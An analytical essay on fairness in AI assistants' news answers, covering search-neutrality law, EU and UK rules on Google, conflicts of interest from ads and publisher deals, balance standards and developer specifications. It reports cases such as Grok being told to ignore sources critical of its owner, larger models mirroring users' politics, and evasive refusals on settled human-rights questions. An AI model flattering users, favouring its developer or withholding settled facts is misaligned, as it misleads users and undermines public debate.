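Search engines resemble AI assistants more than broadcasters do, because they also choose from other people's work and make a new choice for each query. Critics have argued since about 2000 that the law should make search engines neutral. That demand mostly failed because nobody could say what a neutral ranking would look like. But the European Union now has a narrower law that bars dominant search engines from favouring their owners' other products, and regulators are deciding how it applies to AI answers.

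### The argument for neutral search

In 1999 the web had around 800 million pages, and no leading search engine covered more than about a sixth of them. In *Shaping the Web*, Introna and Nissenbaum (2000) argued that search engines systematically gave prominence to some kinds of site and excluded others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. They also doubted that the market would correct this, because people can switch search engines when they get junk results but can't easily notice that a good page is missing.

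As coverage improved, critics worried more about ranking. In *Federal Search Commission?*, Bracha and Pasquale (2008) argued for some regulation of how search engines manipulate their results, and argued that the First Amendment allows such regulation. Pasquale pointed out in testimony to Congress that search companies wanted telephone and cable companies to carry everyone's traffic on equal terms (net neutrality). He thought search engines should accept similar duties.

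Manne and Wright raised the economic objection, complaining that the debate had skipped the question of whether search bias comes from a market failure or does enough harm to justify regulation. This objection is good for shopping, where a customer may find the same kettle cheaper elsewhere, but weaker for news, where Yang found no sign that users prefer answers with better sources.

### Why no ranking is neutral

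Someone who types "rent cap" into a search engine may want the text of the law, this week's news or a calculator for their own rent, and no order of results is best for all three. In *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2010), a reply to the neutrality campaign, the American law professor James Grimmelmann argued that search always involves guessing what different users want, while a regulator needs an objective standard to judge the results by. He argued that most cases for neutrality either avoid this difficulty or impose a standard of right and wrong results that users wouldn't have chosen.

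Search Engine Land's *Deconstructing “Search Neutrality”* lists eight versions of search neutrality that Grimmelmann argued against. The simplest would have search engines treat all websites equally, which would make them useless, because people use a search engine for its preference for some sites over others. Requiring a search engine to publish its ranking method would help spammers as well as honest critics. Matt Cutts, who then led Google's work against web spam, recommended Grimmelmann's essay and, in *An interesting essay on search neutrality*, quoted its conclusion that users turn to intermediaries for protection from site owners' abusive tactics. Google obviously liked this conclusion, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is right.

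The argument that a search engine can't be neutral applies even more strongly to an assistant, which uses fewer sources and also decides which fact to put first. A developer can't honestly promise a neutral selection, but it can promise that certain reasons, such as a publisher's lawsuit against the company, will never affect the selection. Outsiders can try to check that promise.

### Conduit, editor or adviser

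In a later article, Grimmelmann, in *Speech Engines* (2014), described two common pictures of a search engine and proposed a third.

| | What the service does | What the law should require | Fit with an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduit | Carries websites' speech to users | Equal treatment of websites | Poor, because the assistant writes the text |
| Editor | Publishes its own opinion about which pages matter | Very little, as with a newspaper | Better, though no human editor reads the answer |
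| Adviser | Helps each user find what that user wants | Honesty and loyalty to the user | Best, but it leaves out effects on everyone else |

American courts have tended to treat search engines as editors. In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), democracy activists in New York sued the Chinese search engine Baidu for keeping their writing out of its American results. The judge compared Baidu's choices with a newspaper editor's and dismissed the case. That may be good constitutional law, but it doesn't help a user who searches for news of Chinese democracy movements, finds none, and has no way of telling that Baidu is hiding it.

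Grimmelmann's adviser view starts from that user. Tushnet (2013) recorded some objections to it that were raised at a workshop. One was that if there is no perfect ranking, an adviser may differ little from a conduit, since the law would have to allow a range of acceptable results in both cases. Another concerned fiduciaries, such as doctors and trustees, whom the law requires to act in someone else's interest. If trusting a search engine is enough to make it a fiduciary, the review site Yelp might be one too.

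An assistant is a stronger candidate for a fiduciary duty than Yelp, because people explain their situation to it, rely on its account of pages they never open, and sometimes ask it which sources to believe. This doesn't settle whether a court should treat an assistant as a fiduciary, but a developer can accept the duty voluntarily.

### What loyalty to the user means for news

Grimmelmann thinks a user has a case if a search engine deliberately shows results it considers worse than others it could have shown. *Speech Engines Goes Gold* (2014) calls this "underplaying its hand". In an example from the workshop, Google began in August 2012 to rank sites lower if they had attracted many copyright complaints. Grimmelmann objected that neither the law nor users' interests had motivated the change. Grimmelmann doesn't think a website owner has a case merely for disagreeing with a ranking.

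An assistant would be disloyal in the same way if it left out the best report it found on a story because the publisher was suing its developer, or if it softened an account of a scandal to please an advertiser. The developer's reasons matter more than the answer, because an honest assistant could make either choice by mistake. Investigators would therefore need the assistant's instructions, ranking rules and training records as well as its answers.

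An assistant can be loyal to people without telling them what they want to hear. A financial adviser who praised every client's favourite shares would be a bad one. Similarly, the resident who asks why the rent cap is failing presumably wants to know how the cap is doing. If the same resident asks for the landlords' best arguments, the assistant should supply them, but it shouldn't guess from old conversations that the resident sides with landlords and then choose sources to match without saying so.

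However, an assistant could serve every user well and still harm the country. Suppose one newspaper has slightly better reporting than its rivals on most stories. A loyal assistant might cite it in nearly every answer, and each user would get the best available source. The rivals would lose readers and income, and after a few years nobody would be left to catch the newspaper's mistakes. The adviser view offers no obvious way to prevent this, so a dominant assistant also needs to monitor the range of sources it cites across many answers.

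### The narrower rule: don't favour your own products

The EU's *Google Shopping* case was about price-comparison services. Google put its own service in an illustrated box at or near the top of its results, while its ranking algorithms pushed rival services down. The European Commission found that even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, on page four, and that the first page received about 95% of clicks. In 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion. The EU's Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal in September 2024, nearly 14 years after the Commission opened the case.

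A regulator can apply this rule without knowing the correct order of results, because it only has to check whether Google puts its own service through the same ranking process as rival services and displays it the same way. That explains why the rule survived when broader neutrality didn't, although Grimmelmann was sceptical of this version too. But the court said that a dominant company doesn't break competition law merely by treating its own products better, so the Commission had to show why Google's conduct was abusive in that market.

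The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law for very large platforms ("gatekeepers"), removed much of that burden. Since March 2024 it has prohibited Google from ranking its own services more favourably than similar ones from other companies. On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €460 million for breaking this rule, part of a total of €890 million in fines under the DMA (*Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026).

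PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* sets out the Commission's test, which is met when Google offers a service distinct from its search engine, other companies offer similar services that also appear in the results, and Google treats its own more favourably. Favourable treatment includes pictures, more information and buttons, as well as a higher position. The nine services that met the test range from hotel listings to a solitaire game. The Commission didn't have to prove that anyone had been harmed, which helps explain why the process took 28 months instead of 14 years.

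In September, Google changed its European results and warned that the change made them worse. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* that every figure behind the warning came from Google.

### Whether the European rule covers AI answers

The July decision doesn't cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search. The European Commission says only that Google has made proposals for applying the decision's principles to them, and that talks will continue. PPC Land found no timetable.

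The legal difficulty is whether an AI answer is a separate service or just a new kind of search result. Google argued that search results can take any format, including a direct answer, and the Commission accepted this. But it decided that a box of results stops being part of the search engine if Google fills it from a pre-selected pool instead of the whole web. It used this reasoning against Google's sports panel, which relies mostly on licensed data. By the same logic, a Google AI answer built mainly from licensed news would be easier to challenge than one built from a search of the whole web.

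Even if the ban covers AI answers, it would do little for fairness between newspapers. Google doesn't own a newspaper, so it could cite the Guardian ten times as often as the Telegraph without favouring itself. The ban fits better if the answer itself is the product that Google favours, since Google puts its own summary of the rent cap above a newspaper article that also explains it.

French publishers make a similar complaint, although mostly under ordinary competition law. AI Overviews reached France on 22 July 2026. By August a group of daily newspapers had gone to the national competition authority, according to Euronews' *Google AI summaries* (2026). In October five other organisations complained to the European Commission, which has been investigating Google's use of publishers' content since December 2025. In *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*,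 Rijo (2026) notes that the five organisations' public statement contains no traffic figures, so outsiders can't yet judge how much they have lost.

The investigation, which is still open, may depend on whether publishers have a real choice. Google has offered to let them keep their articles out of AI search without losing their place in ordinary results. Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026) reports that the Commission asked publishers over the summer whether they would use this option.

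### The British and German rules

Google's offer to publishers coincided with a British order. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which lets the CMA set rules for Google alone. The designation covered AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the separate Gemini assistant. For readers this is an odd distinction, because either product could give a similar answer to the same question about the rent cap.

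The CMA imposed its first rules in June 2026. Google must let publishers withdraw from its AI features and must attribute their content more clearly (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Let Websites Opt Out Of AI Search Features In UK*). It must also not lower the search ranking of publishers that withdraw (Stan, 2026, *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*).

This is fair to publishers, but it could make answers worse. If the newspapers with the best reporters withdraw and a state broadcaster or a site full of AI-generated articles stays, a larger share of the news available to the assistant will come from the sources that stay. Payment might persuade good newspapers to stay, but it creates its own conflict of interest.

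A second rule requires Google to rank unpaid results fairly, including those in AI Overviews. Google must also give notice before significant changes to its ranking, as Southern (2026) reports in *Google Must Give Notice Before Significant Ranking Changes*. Saran (2026), in *CMA puts in place fair ranking measures on Google Search*, describes the duty as ranking "objectively", a word that Grimmelmann thought no regulator could define. The duty makes more sense as a requirement to apply the same criteria to every site than as a requirement to find the correct order. Advance notice would help news outlets, because one that disappears from answers overnight could at least find out whether Google had changed something.

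The CMA hasn't finished its next rule, which would make Google offer people a choice of search service. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants*, describes a proposed screen in the Chrome browser that users couldn't skip. Wraight (2026), in *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule*, reports that the CMA was still analysing responses in early November. Such a screen would give people the access to rival advisers that Grimmelmann wanted. It could also lead many people to start using an assistant sooner than they otherwise would.

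Germany has the rule closest to the problem of news. Its Interstate Media Treaty, in force since November 2020, applies to "media intermediaries", services such as search engines and social networks that select and present other people's journalism. Those with more than a million monthly users in Germany must publish the main criteria they use to select and rank content. An intermediary with particularly strong influence over how visible journalistic offerings are must not discriminate between them. It discriminates if, without good reason, it systematically departs from its published criteria to help or harm an offering, or if the criteria themselves systematically and unfairly disadvantage one.

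This avoids much of Grimmelmann's objection, because the company chooses the standard and the regulator mainly checks whether the company follows it. If an assistant's developer said it preferred original reporting, but the assistant kept passing over the neighbourhood site that first obtained the city's figures, the site would have a specific complaint. But a company can publish criteria so vague that it almost never violates them.

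It is unclear whether the treaty covers assistants, because its definition excludes services that combine other people's journalism into an overall offering. An assistant that turns four articles into one answer arguably does this, while a list of links clearly doesn't. If so, the treaty would apply less to an assistant the more completely it replaced the original articles.

### Advertising beside answers

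The same idea, that the owner's interests mustn't affect a gateway's choices, can guide developers where the law doesn't apply. Advertising is the oldest conflict of interest. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, warned in 1998 that search engines funded by advertising would be biased towards their advertisers. Google later built its business on advertising and kept ads separate from the unpaid results.

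When OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised to label ads, keep them separate from the text of answers, and not let them influence answers or appear near politics. Anthropic said the following month that Claude would stay free of ads. OpenAI's exclusion of politics is useful for news, but much of the news that advertisers dislike isn't political. An airline would rather not advertise beside an answer about a crash, and it would also prefer the answer to be shorter and less alarming.

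Keeping the advertising system's information from the model that writes the answer is a better safeguard than a label, which can't prevent this kind of influence. The advertising system might use a finished answer to choose an ad, but the model should never receive data on which ads are available or how much advertisers pay for them. The developer also shouldn't train the model on advertising revenue, since the model could learn to favour advertisers without any instruction to do so.

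Outsiders can look for an effect of ads on answers by asking versions with and without ads the same questions about advertisers. OpenAI started with ads only on its free and cheapest plans, which makes the comparison possible. But expensive plans often use better models, which might also explain a difference in the answers.

### Deals with publishers

Licensing deals create a subtler conflict. Paying for journalism helps the people who produce it, and a deal may give an assistant articles it couldn't otherwise read. But the developer may want to show its partners that the deal is worth renewing. In May 2024, Adweek reported on a leaked OpenAI pitch that offered publishers priority placement in ChatGPT conversations. If a publisher can buy a higher position, the assistant is no longer choosing its sources for the user's benefit alone.

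There is little evidence on whether deals with publishers change citations. ChatGPT uses the Guardian heavily, and the Guardian has a deal with OpenAI. That might be favouritism, but it might also be because the Guardian is free to read. A deal also doesn't guarantee good treatment. In March 2025 Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar reported in the Columbia Journalism Review that they had given ChatGPT ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, whose owner had a deal with OpenAI. ChatGPT correctly identified one of them and didn't link to it.

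A better test would follow a newspaper before and after it signs a deal. Suppose its share of citations rises from 4% to 12% in the assistant with the deal, and from 5% to 6% in an assistant without one. Subtracting the second change from the first leaves a seven-point increase that may be due to the deal. But if the newspaper had previously blocked the first assistant, access alone might explain the increase. Researchers could compare it with a similar newspaper that gives the assistant access without payment. If that newspaper gets about 11% of citations, access probably explains most of the increase, but if it gets 5%, the assistant may be favouring its partner.

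According to PPC Land, the Commission held in its DMA decision that Google doesn't treat other companies equally if they must, without justification, become its business partners to get the same prominence. This suggests that a deal with a publisher may give an assistant access to an article, but shouldn't give the article a better position once the assistant has read it. The developer should publish a list of its partners and their share of citations, so that others can check whether the assistant favors them.

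### News about the developer and its rivals

An assistant's conflict of interest is clearest when the story is about the company that made it. If someone asks Gemini whether the EU was right to fine Google, the answer should include Google's claim that the remedy made search worse, but also say that Google has a stake in the dispute and makes Gemini. An assistant from a rival company has the opposite conflict, since its developer may gain if Google looks bad.

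Owners can interfere directly. In February 2025 users discovered that Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, had standing instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. In July 2025 users saw a new version of Grok looking up Musk's opinions before answering questions about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and xAI changed its instructions again. Users caught both problems because they could see Grok's instructions or its searches. A preference that came from training would have been much harder to find.

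Some developers have written rules against this. Anthropic's constitution, its behaviour specification for Claude, says that the company's interests should get no special weight in how Claude informs people, and that Claude should help with a critical news story about Anthropic as it would with one about anyone else. OpenAI's specification tells its models not to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. These rules state what the developers intend, but a model can fail to follow them.

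Researchers could test assistants for bias about their own developers by asking several of them about the same lawsuits, fines and safety failures at each AI company. If four other assistants mention a company's fine in 90% of their answers and the company's own assistant mentions it in 60%, the company should explain the difference. It should also worry about the opposite result, because a company that wants to look independent might train its assistant to criticize it more than the facts justify.

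## What does balance require on a contested question?

A television channel can put two politicians in a studio and leave viewers to judge. An assistant has to write both sides of the argument itself, so it needs a standard for how much room to give each view and which claims to state as fact. People who ask for "balance" can mean at least four different standards, and an answer that meets one may fail another.

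Suppose a user asks, "Should my country cut immigration?" The country has 60 million people, and last year 300,000 more people moved in than left.

| Standard | What it requires | What this user would get |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space | The same amount of room for each side | One paragraph for a cut and one of the same length against |
| Due weight | Room in proportion to the evidence or expert support behind each view | Mostly the best-supported research on wages, housing and public finances |
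| Even-handedness | The same quality of help for opposing requests | No particular answer, but equally good speeches for and against a cut if users ask for them |
| Range of reasonable views | Every position that a reasonable, informed person might hold | The cases for a large cut, a cut in some visas only, no change, and an increase |

### Equal space and false balance

Anyone can check for equal space by counting words. The standard also spares developers from judging who is right, which appeals to those who expect complaints from both parties. But someone still has to decide what the sides are, and a voter who wants immigration policy to admit fewer foreign students and more foreign nurses may fit neither. Treating the midpoint between two parties as the fair position also rewards extreme demands. If one party wants no cut to immigration and the other raises its proposed cut from 50,000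 to 250,000, the midpoint moves from 25,000 to 125,000, although nothing about immigration has changed.

A worse problem is false balance, which means presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence favours one. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined 636 articles about global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the views that humans were contributing to warming and that natural variation could explain it. Another 35% reported both views but emphasised the human contribution. Some of the early articles are debatable, because scientists were less certain in 1988 than in 2002, but the UN's climate panel had already concluded in 1995 that the evidence pointed to a human influence. Reporters could mislead readers without being hostile to climate science, just by following a professional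 habit of quoting both sides.

Telling readers how many experts hold each view may not be enough to prevent this. In an experiment by Koehler (2016), people saw how many economists on a panel agreed with various statements. Those who also read a comment from each side were worse at distinguishing the issues on which nearly all the economists agreed from those on which they were split. An assistant that mentions a consensus and then gives a dissenter half the answer may therefore mislead users.

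### Due weight and Wikipedia

Wikipedia has probably the best-developed alternative. Its "neutral point of view" policy asks editors to represent significant views in proportion to their prominence in reliable published sources, not their popularity with the public. The policy borrows a test from Jimmy Wales, the site's co-founder. If most experts hold a view, an editor should easily be able to support it from standard reference works. If a significant minority holds it, the editor should be able to name prominent supporters. The views of a tiny minority don't belong in the encyclopedia, except perhaps in an article about those views.

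Wikipedia's article on the Earth therefore doesn't weigh up the case for a flat Earth. Under the policy, editors also shouldn't state opinions as facts, or facts as opinions, as in "some scientists believe that the climate is warming".

Due weight works well for part of the immigration question. A user who asks what immigration does to wages should mainly hear what most of the good studies found. But due weight can't settle whether to cut immigration. If 80% of economists opposed a cut, giving their position 80% of the answer would treat their priorities as evidence. Economists know more than other people about wages, but not about how much a country should value cultural continuity or what it owes to refugees.

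An assistant that gives views due weight also repeats the experts' mistakes. In 2020 many news organisations treated the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory as a debunked conspiracy theory, but American intelligence agencies later disagreed with each other about whether it was true. An assistant can limit this damage by explaining why experts hold a view and how sure they are, instead of just reporting the view.

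Even Wikipedia often falls short of its neutrality policy. *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2012) measured the slant of about 28,000 articles on American politics and found that the early ones leaned Democratic on average. The average later moved towards the centre, but mainly because people added articles with the opposite slant rather than correcting the old ones, so someone who read a single article gained little.

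### Even-handedness and the range of reasonable views

Even-handedness applies to how the assistant treats requests, and testers check it with mirrored prompts, which differ only in the political side they take. Someone who wants a speech for cutting immigration and someone who wants one against it should both get specific evidence, with similar effort and a similar number of caveats. This test catches a slant that the other standards miss, where the assistant helps both sides but lectures one of them.

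However, two equally misleading speeches would pass the test. The assistant also shouldn't pretend, for the sake of even-handedness, that the evidence is evenly split. If one user asks for research showing that immigration lowers average wages and another asks for research showing that it doesn't, the second should get a longer list, because more of the research supports that conclusion.

The fourth standard is to present the range of reasonable views instead of just two sides. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, call it reasonable pluralism, after the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that people in a free society would always hold conflicting but reasonable views. Rawls deliberately left "reasonable" vague, so a developer has to decide what qualifies. One workable threshold is that a view has either substantial public support or serious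 scholarly defenders, and doesn't depend on a false claim. Few voters want open borders, for example, but the political philosopher Joseph Carens has defended them at length, so the position deserves a sentence. Fisher and colleagues warn that such answers can become very long, and can create false balance if they treat weak views as equal to strong ones.

### Separating facts from values

The four standards conflict less if the assistant divides the question into parts.

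**Settled facts** about immigration include how many people arrived, on which visas, and what the law allows. The assistant should state these in its own voice, even if a politician denies them. Adding "according to supporters of immigration" to an official count would make the count look like an opinion.

**Disputed facts** are matters that evidence could settle but hasn't. In 1980, about 125,000 Cubans left the port of Mariel for the United States, and those who settled in Miami increased its workforce by about 7%. The economist David Card found in 1990 that this had almost no effect on the wages of less-skilled workers there. In 2017, George Borjas found that wages had fallen by 10% to 30% among men who hadn't finished high school. Other economists replied that his sample was small and that its make-up had changed during those years. Due weight is the right standard here. The assistant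 should first report that a 2016 review by the US National Academies found that immigration had little long-run effect on overall wages, then explain that economists still disagree about the lowest-paid workers.

People who agree on the facts can still make different value judgements. Two people might agree that cutting immigration would raise cleaners' wages slightly and leave hospitals short of nurses, but disagree about whether to do it. The assistant should present the range of reasonable views on these value judgements without ranking them by how many experts hold each one.

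For the imaginary country, a short answer might read:

> Net immigration was 300,000 last year, about 0.5% of the population. About half were students and their families, so a large cut would be hard to make without including them. Most research finds that immigration has little effect on average wages, but economists disagree about whether the lowest-paid workers lose out. New arrivals also push up rents, especially where few homes are being built. People who want a cut tend to prioritize housing, public services and slower cultural change, while those who oppose one tend to prioritize hospital staffing, university funding and the interests of the migrants themselves. Others would keep the total the same but change who gets a visa. If you tell me what matters most to you, I can explain how a cut would affect it.

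The answer makes claims about wages and rents that someone could disprove, but it doesn't take a side on the cut. A strict rule of equal space would have required pairing the sentence about average wages with another claiming a large effect.

### What developers ask their models to do

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's models should by default answer factual questions from the evidence and give context on moral questions without taking a stance. But they should say clearly that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong. They must never steer users towards an agenda of their own, and OpenAI counts selective emphasis and refusing to discuss a controversial subject as forms of steering.

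These rules combine several of the four standards. Models should give views attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support", which is a version of due weight. But the two criteria can conflict, since a widely accepted view may have little evidence behind it. OpenAI also doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. Under a separate rule, models should generally argue for any point on the spectrum of opinion if a user asks.

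The sample answer on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy comes closer to giving each side equal space. It has a paragraph of benefits, a paragraph of drawbacks and a closing sentence about balancing revenue, economic effects and values. It contains no figures or research findings, so a user would learn what each side predicts but not how often such predictions have come true.

OpenAI revised the document again in August 2026 and, according to its *Model Release Notes*, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters a lot for news.

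OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a user or business customer can change a default such as objectivity only with an explicit instruction, so that the change is visible. Users don't always see the change, though. A company that builds a product on an OpenAI model can instruct the model to oppose affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the product's users may not know. OpenAI promises never to deliberately compromise objectivity through its own standing instructions in ChatGPT.

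Anthropic's guidance in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) relies more on the model's judgement. It says Claude should offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views, and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. One reason it gives is the scale of Claude's influence. It also rules out misleading people through selective emphasis, even if every statement is true. But it criticises deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy, which it calls "epistemic cowardice".

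Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) is more specific about politics. It says Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Claude should also be able to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support. According to one character trait that Anthropic has used in training, it isn't Claude's place to push people to challenge their perspectives. This could discourage Claude from correcting someone who believes that immigration is ten times its real level. But Anthropic also asks for factual accuracy on every topic, so the guidance probably means that Claude should give the right number without lecturing.

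Other large developers have published less. Google's overview of its Gemini app says the app should offer several perspectives on subjective topics unless the user asks for a particular one. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said it wanted them to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue. In July 2025, xAI's published instructions for Grok 4 required it to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question and to assume that media viewpoints are biased. That assumption makes due weight hard to apply, because the assistant would discount much of the reporting it needs to weigh.

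### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher and colleagues argue that no AI system can be truly neutral about politics. The centre of the spectrum is a political position, and even the ideal of neutrality favours certain values, such as tolerance. Staying silent tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality is also technically difficult because models learn from biased text and biased human ratings, and their answers vary by chance.

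"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It" concludes that developers should aim to approximate neutrality, since neutrality can be a matter of degree. This seems right. In the immigration debate, one side says "illegal aliens" and the other says "undocumented neighbours". "People without legal status" isn't perfectly neutral, but fewer people on either side would object to it.

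Fisher and colleagues describe eight ways to approximate neutrality. Four apply to a single answer: refusing, giving related information without answering, presenting the reasonable views, and labelling the answer's bias. Three apply to a whole system: treating all users alike, mirroring each user's politics, and publishing the system's known biases. The eighth is to have many systems with different biases, so that people can compare them.

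The eighth approach wouldn't help much if most people relied on one assistant, and refusing to answer would leave them without the news. The best combination for such an assistant is probably to present the reasonable views, give all users the same facts and publish its known biases. Labels on individual answers are a weaker safeguard, since in Fisher's earlier experiments people who noticed a chatbot's bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't.

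Balance is also difficult because the political middle differs between countries. Denmark's Social Democrats, a centre-left party, have supported asylum rules that would put them on the right in many other places. An assistant that learned where the middle is from American text could describe ordinary Danish politics as extreme. Anthropic says its test of political bias focuses mainly on current American debates. The middle also moves over time. In 1996, 27% of Americans told the polling company Gallup that the law should recognise same-sex marriages, and by 2021, 70% did.

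The assistant should therefore take the range of views from the country the question is about, even if the user lives elsewhere. The facts shouldn't change with the country, and a government shouldn't be able to narrow the range through censorship. OpenAI's sample answer about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests describes the massacre and explains that China censors discussion of it. An assistant that looked only for the middle of the opinions permitted in China would leave out both the massacre and the censorship.

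### Vague answers and mild wording

An assistant that avoids giving opinions can easily start avoiding facts too. In many countries, for example, the politically charged question of whether immigrants commit more crime has a fairly clear answer. In the United States, immigrants are about 60% less likely to be in prison than people born there, according to Abramitzky, Boustan and colleagues (2023). In Sweden, the national crime prevention council reported in 2021 that people born abroad were 2.5 times as likely to be suspected of a crime as people born in Sweden to two Swedish-born parents. Differences in age, sex and income explained part of the gap. If the assistant replied in both countries that the subject is complex and sensitive, it would avoid complaints but hide two findings, each disliked by a different side of the debate.

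Tests of political bias can reward vague answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a disagreement between two models used to grade other models' answers. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them only acknowledged that the issue was complex and that people disagreed. Claude gave such pairs lower scores. A developer that relied on the more lenient grader could end up with an assistant that says very little about politics.

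Older models were also vague about matters with little dispute. Fisher and colleagues turned statements based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 68.8% of them by presenting several views and avoided another 16.7%. Some of that caution was defensible, because people do argue about some of the rights in the Declaration, such as paid holidays, but it also bans slavery and torture, which few people defend.

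Mild wording is harder to test for, because an answer can include every fact and still make a serious wrong sound minor. "Clashes left 40 protesters dead" is calm, but if soldiers fired on an unarmed crowd, it hides who did what. The more specific "soldiers shot and killed 40 unarmed protesters" fixes this and conveys the seriousness through facts, without angry adjectives.

Legal and moral labels need more care. International courts have ruled that the killings at Srebrenica in 1995 were genocide, so an assistant should call them that, not write that "some describe" them that way. Where no court has ruled, it should say who uses the word, who rejects it and what happened. Some people will find that too cautious during an atrocity, and they may be right. But a wrong accusation from an assistant that most people rely on would do a lot of damage, and users can still judge the events from an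 exact account.

### Adapting the answer to the user

People don't all need the same answer. Someone on a student visa who asks about a plan to cut immigration probably wants to know whether it covers students, while an economist doesn't need net immigration explained. Someone asking in Polish should get an answer in Polish, with terms that Polish readers know. These changes make the facts easier to use without altering them.

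Adapting to a user's politics is riskier. Fisher and colleagues contrast an assistant that answers everyone alike with one that mirrors each user's views. The second gives people more control and may be more pleasant to use, but it can reinforce their biases. They also note that people prefer models that agree with them. A developer who judges answers by users' ratings will therefore push the assistant towards flattery.

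Language models can pick up this habit without anyone intending it. Perez and colleagues (2022) gave models a short biography of the user, such as a conservative or a liberal, before asking for the model's opinion. Larger models were more likely to repeat the view the biography suggested. Those models are now old, but an assistant with a memory of past chats has far more information about the user than a short biography provides.

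OpenAI's rule against flattery is that the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrased the question. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) similarly says that users' settings should affect how ChatGPT communicates facts, not the facts themselves. The two are hard to separate completely, because a user who asks for short answers will get fewer facts, and an assistant told to sound encouraging may drop the discouraging ones.

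Choosing facts to suit each user's politics also harms public debate. Suppose the research on immigration includes eight main findings, four of which please each side. If the assistant gives each user the four they will like and two of the others, everything it says is true and everyone hears something unwelcome. But two users with opposite politics would have only four of the eight findings in common. Research by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that tailoring adds little to a chatbot's persuasiveness, so the greater risk may be that people lose a common set of facts to argue about.

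A developer can test an assistant for balance by posing as two users with opposite politics, asking the same question as each, and comparing the factual claims in the answers. Any difference should come from something one of the users asked for. If a user says they care most about cleaners' wages, the assistant can spend most of its answer on wages, as long as it includes the findings that don't support the user's view.

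Requests for persuasion need a different limit. In one of OpenAI's examples, a father of two daughters says he is thinking of voting for one candidate and asks the model to change his mind. The model can offer information relevant to his interests and general arguments for the other candidate, but not arguments tailored to persuade him. Otherwise, anyone could get a message aimed at a specific voter by pretending to be that voter. The distinction is hard to draw, because information chosen for a father of daughters may persuade him too. For example, the assistant could tell him how cutting immigration would affect his local school, but it shouldn't play on his fears for his children.

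A user can still ask openly for one side. Even a standing preference for conservative commentary is reasonable if the assistant applies it only to commentary and reminds the user that it is on. If that user asks how many immigrants arrived last year or what happened to wages, the assistant should give the same answer it gives everyone else.

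## What should an assistant tell people about its sources and choices?

A user can't tell from the text alone whether an answer about immigration is fair. The assistant may have picked good studies for good reasons, or it may have taken half its facts from a website funded by a political party.

In its answer, an assistant can say who reported each main claim, when they reported it, and how certain the claim is. It can also disclose who owns and funds each source, and any political ties the source has. It can explain how it selects sources, when the selection rules change, and which errors the developer knows about.

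Doing one of these well doesn't make up for missing the others. "The free weekly reported on Tuesday that landlords are selling up" includes the outlet and the day, but not that the weekly was reprinting a landlords' statement, or that the assistant couldn't read the city's own figures because the city's website blocks it.

### Partisan sites that look like local newspapers

In September 2026, NewsGuard's analysts published an audit in Politico of seven chatbots' answers to questions about US elections. The questions involved 12 partisan websites that look like local newspapers, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site, but only one answer identified a site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

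ChatGPT cited these sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%. Each chatbot gave only about 24 answers, so the order of the five in between means little. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, but the progressive networks had also published far more articles. NewsGuard seems to have built its questions around these sites, so chatbots would probably cite them less often when answering ordinary election questions.

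NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result. It charges $4.95 a month for a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, and in June it launched its own news chatbot (NewsGuard, 2026).

NPR found the same problem separately. In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) describes asking ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, a "local news" site whose 16 stories were all about McCann. *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that ChatGPT cited the network behind such sites in 19 responses, about half of NPR's test. Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so the problem is at least partly avoidable.

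NPR couldn't find out who runs the network, so the assistant couldn't follow a rule to name each source's owner here. But anyone can see that the site names no owner and writes about only one candidate, and the assistant could report that. Better still, it could take McCann's plan from the campaign's website and say so.

In other cases the owner is easy to find. Novaknown notes that a local newspaper, the Juneau Independent, had identified the groups behind two of the Alaskan sites by 7 August, seven weeks before the audit came out, so one more search might have been enough to identify them.

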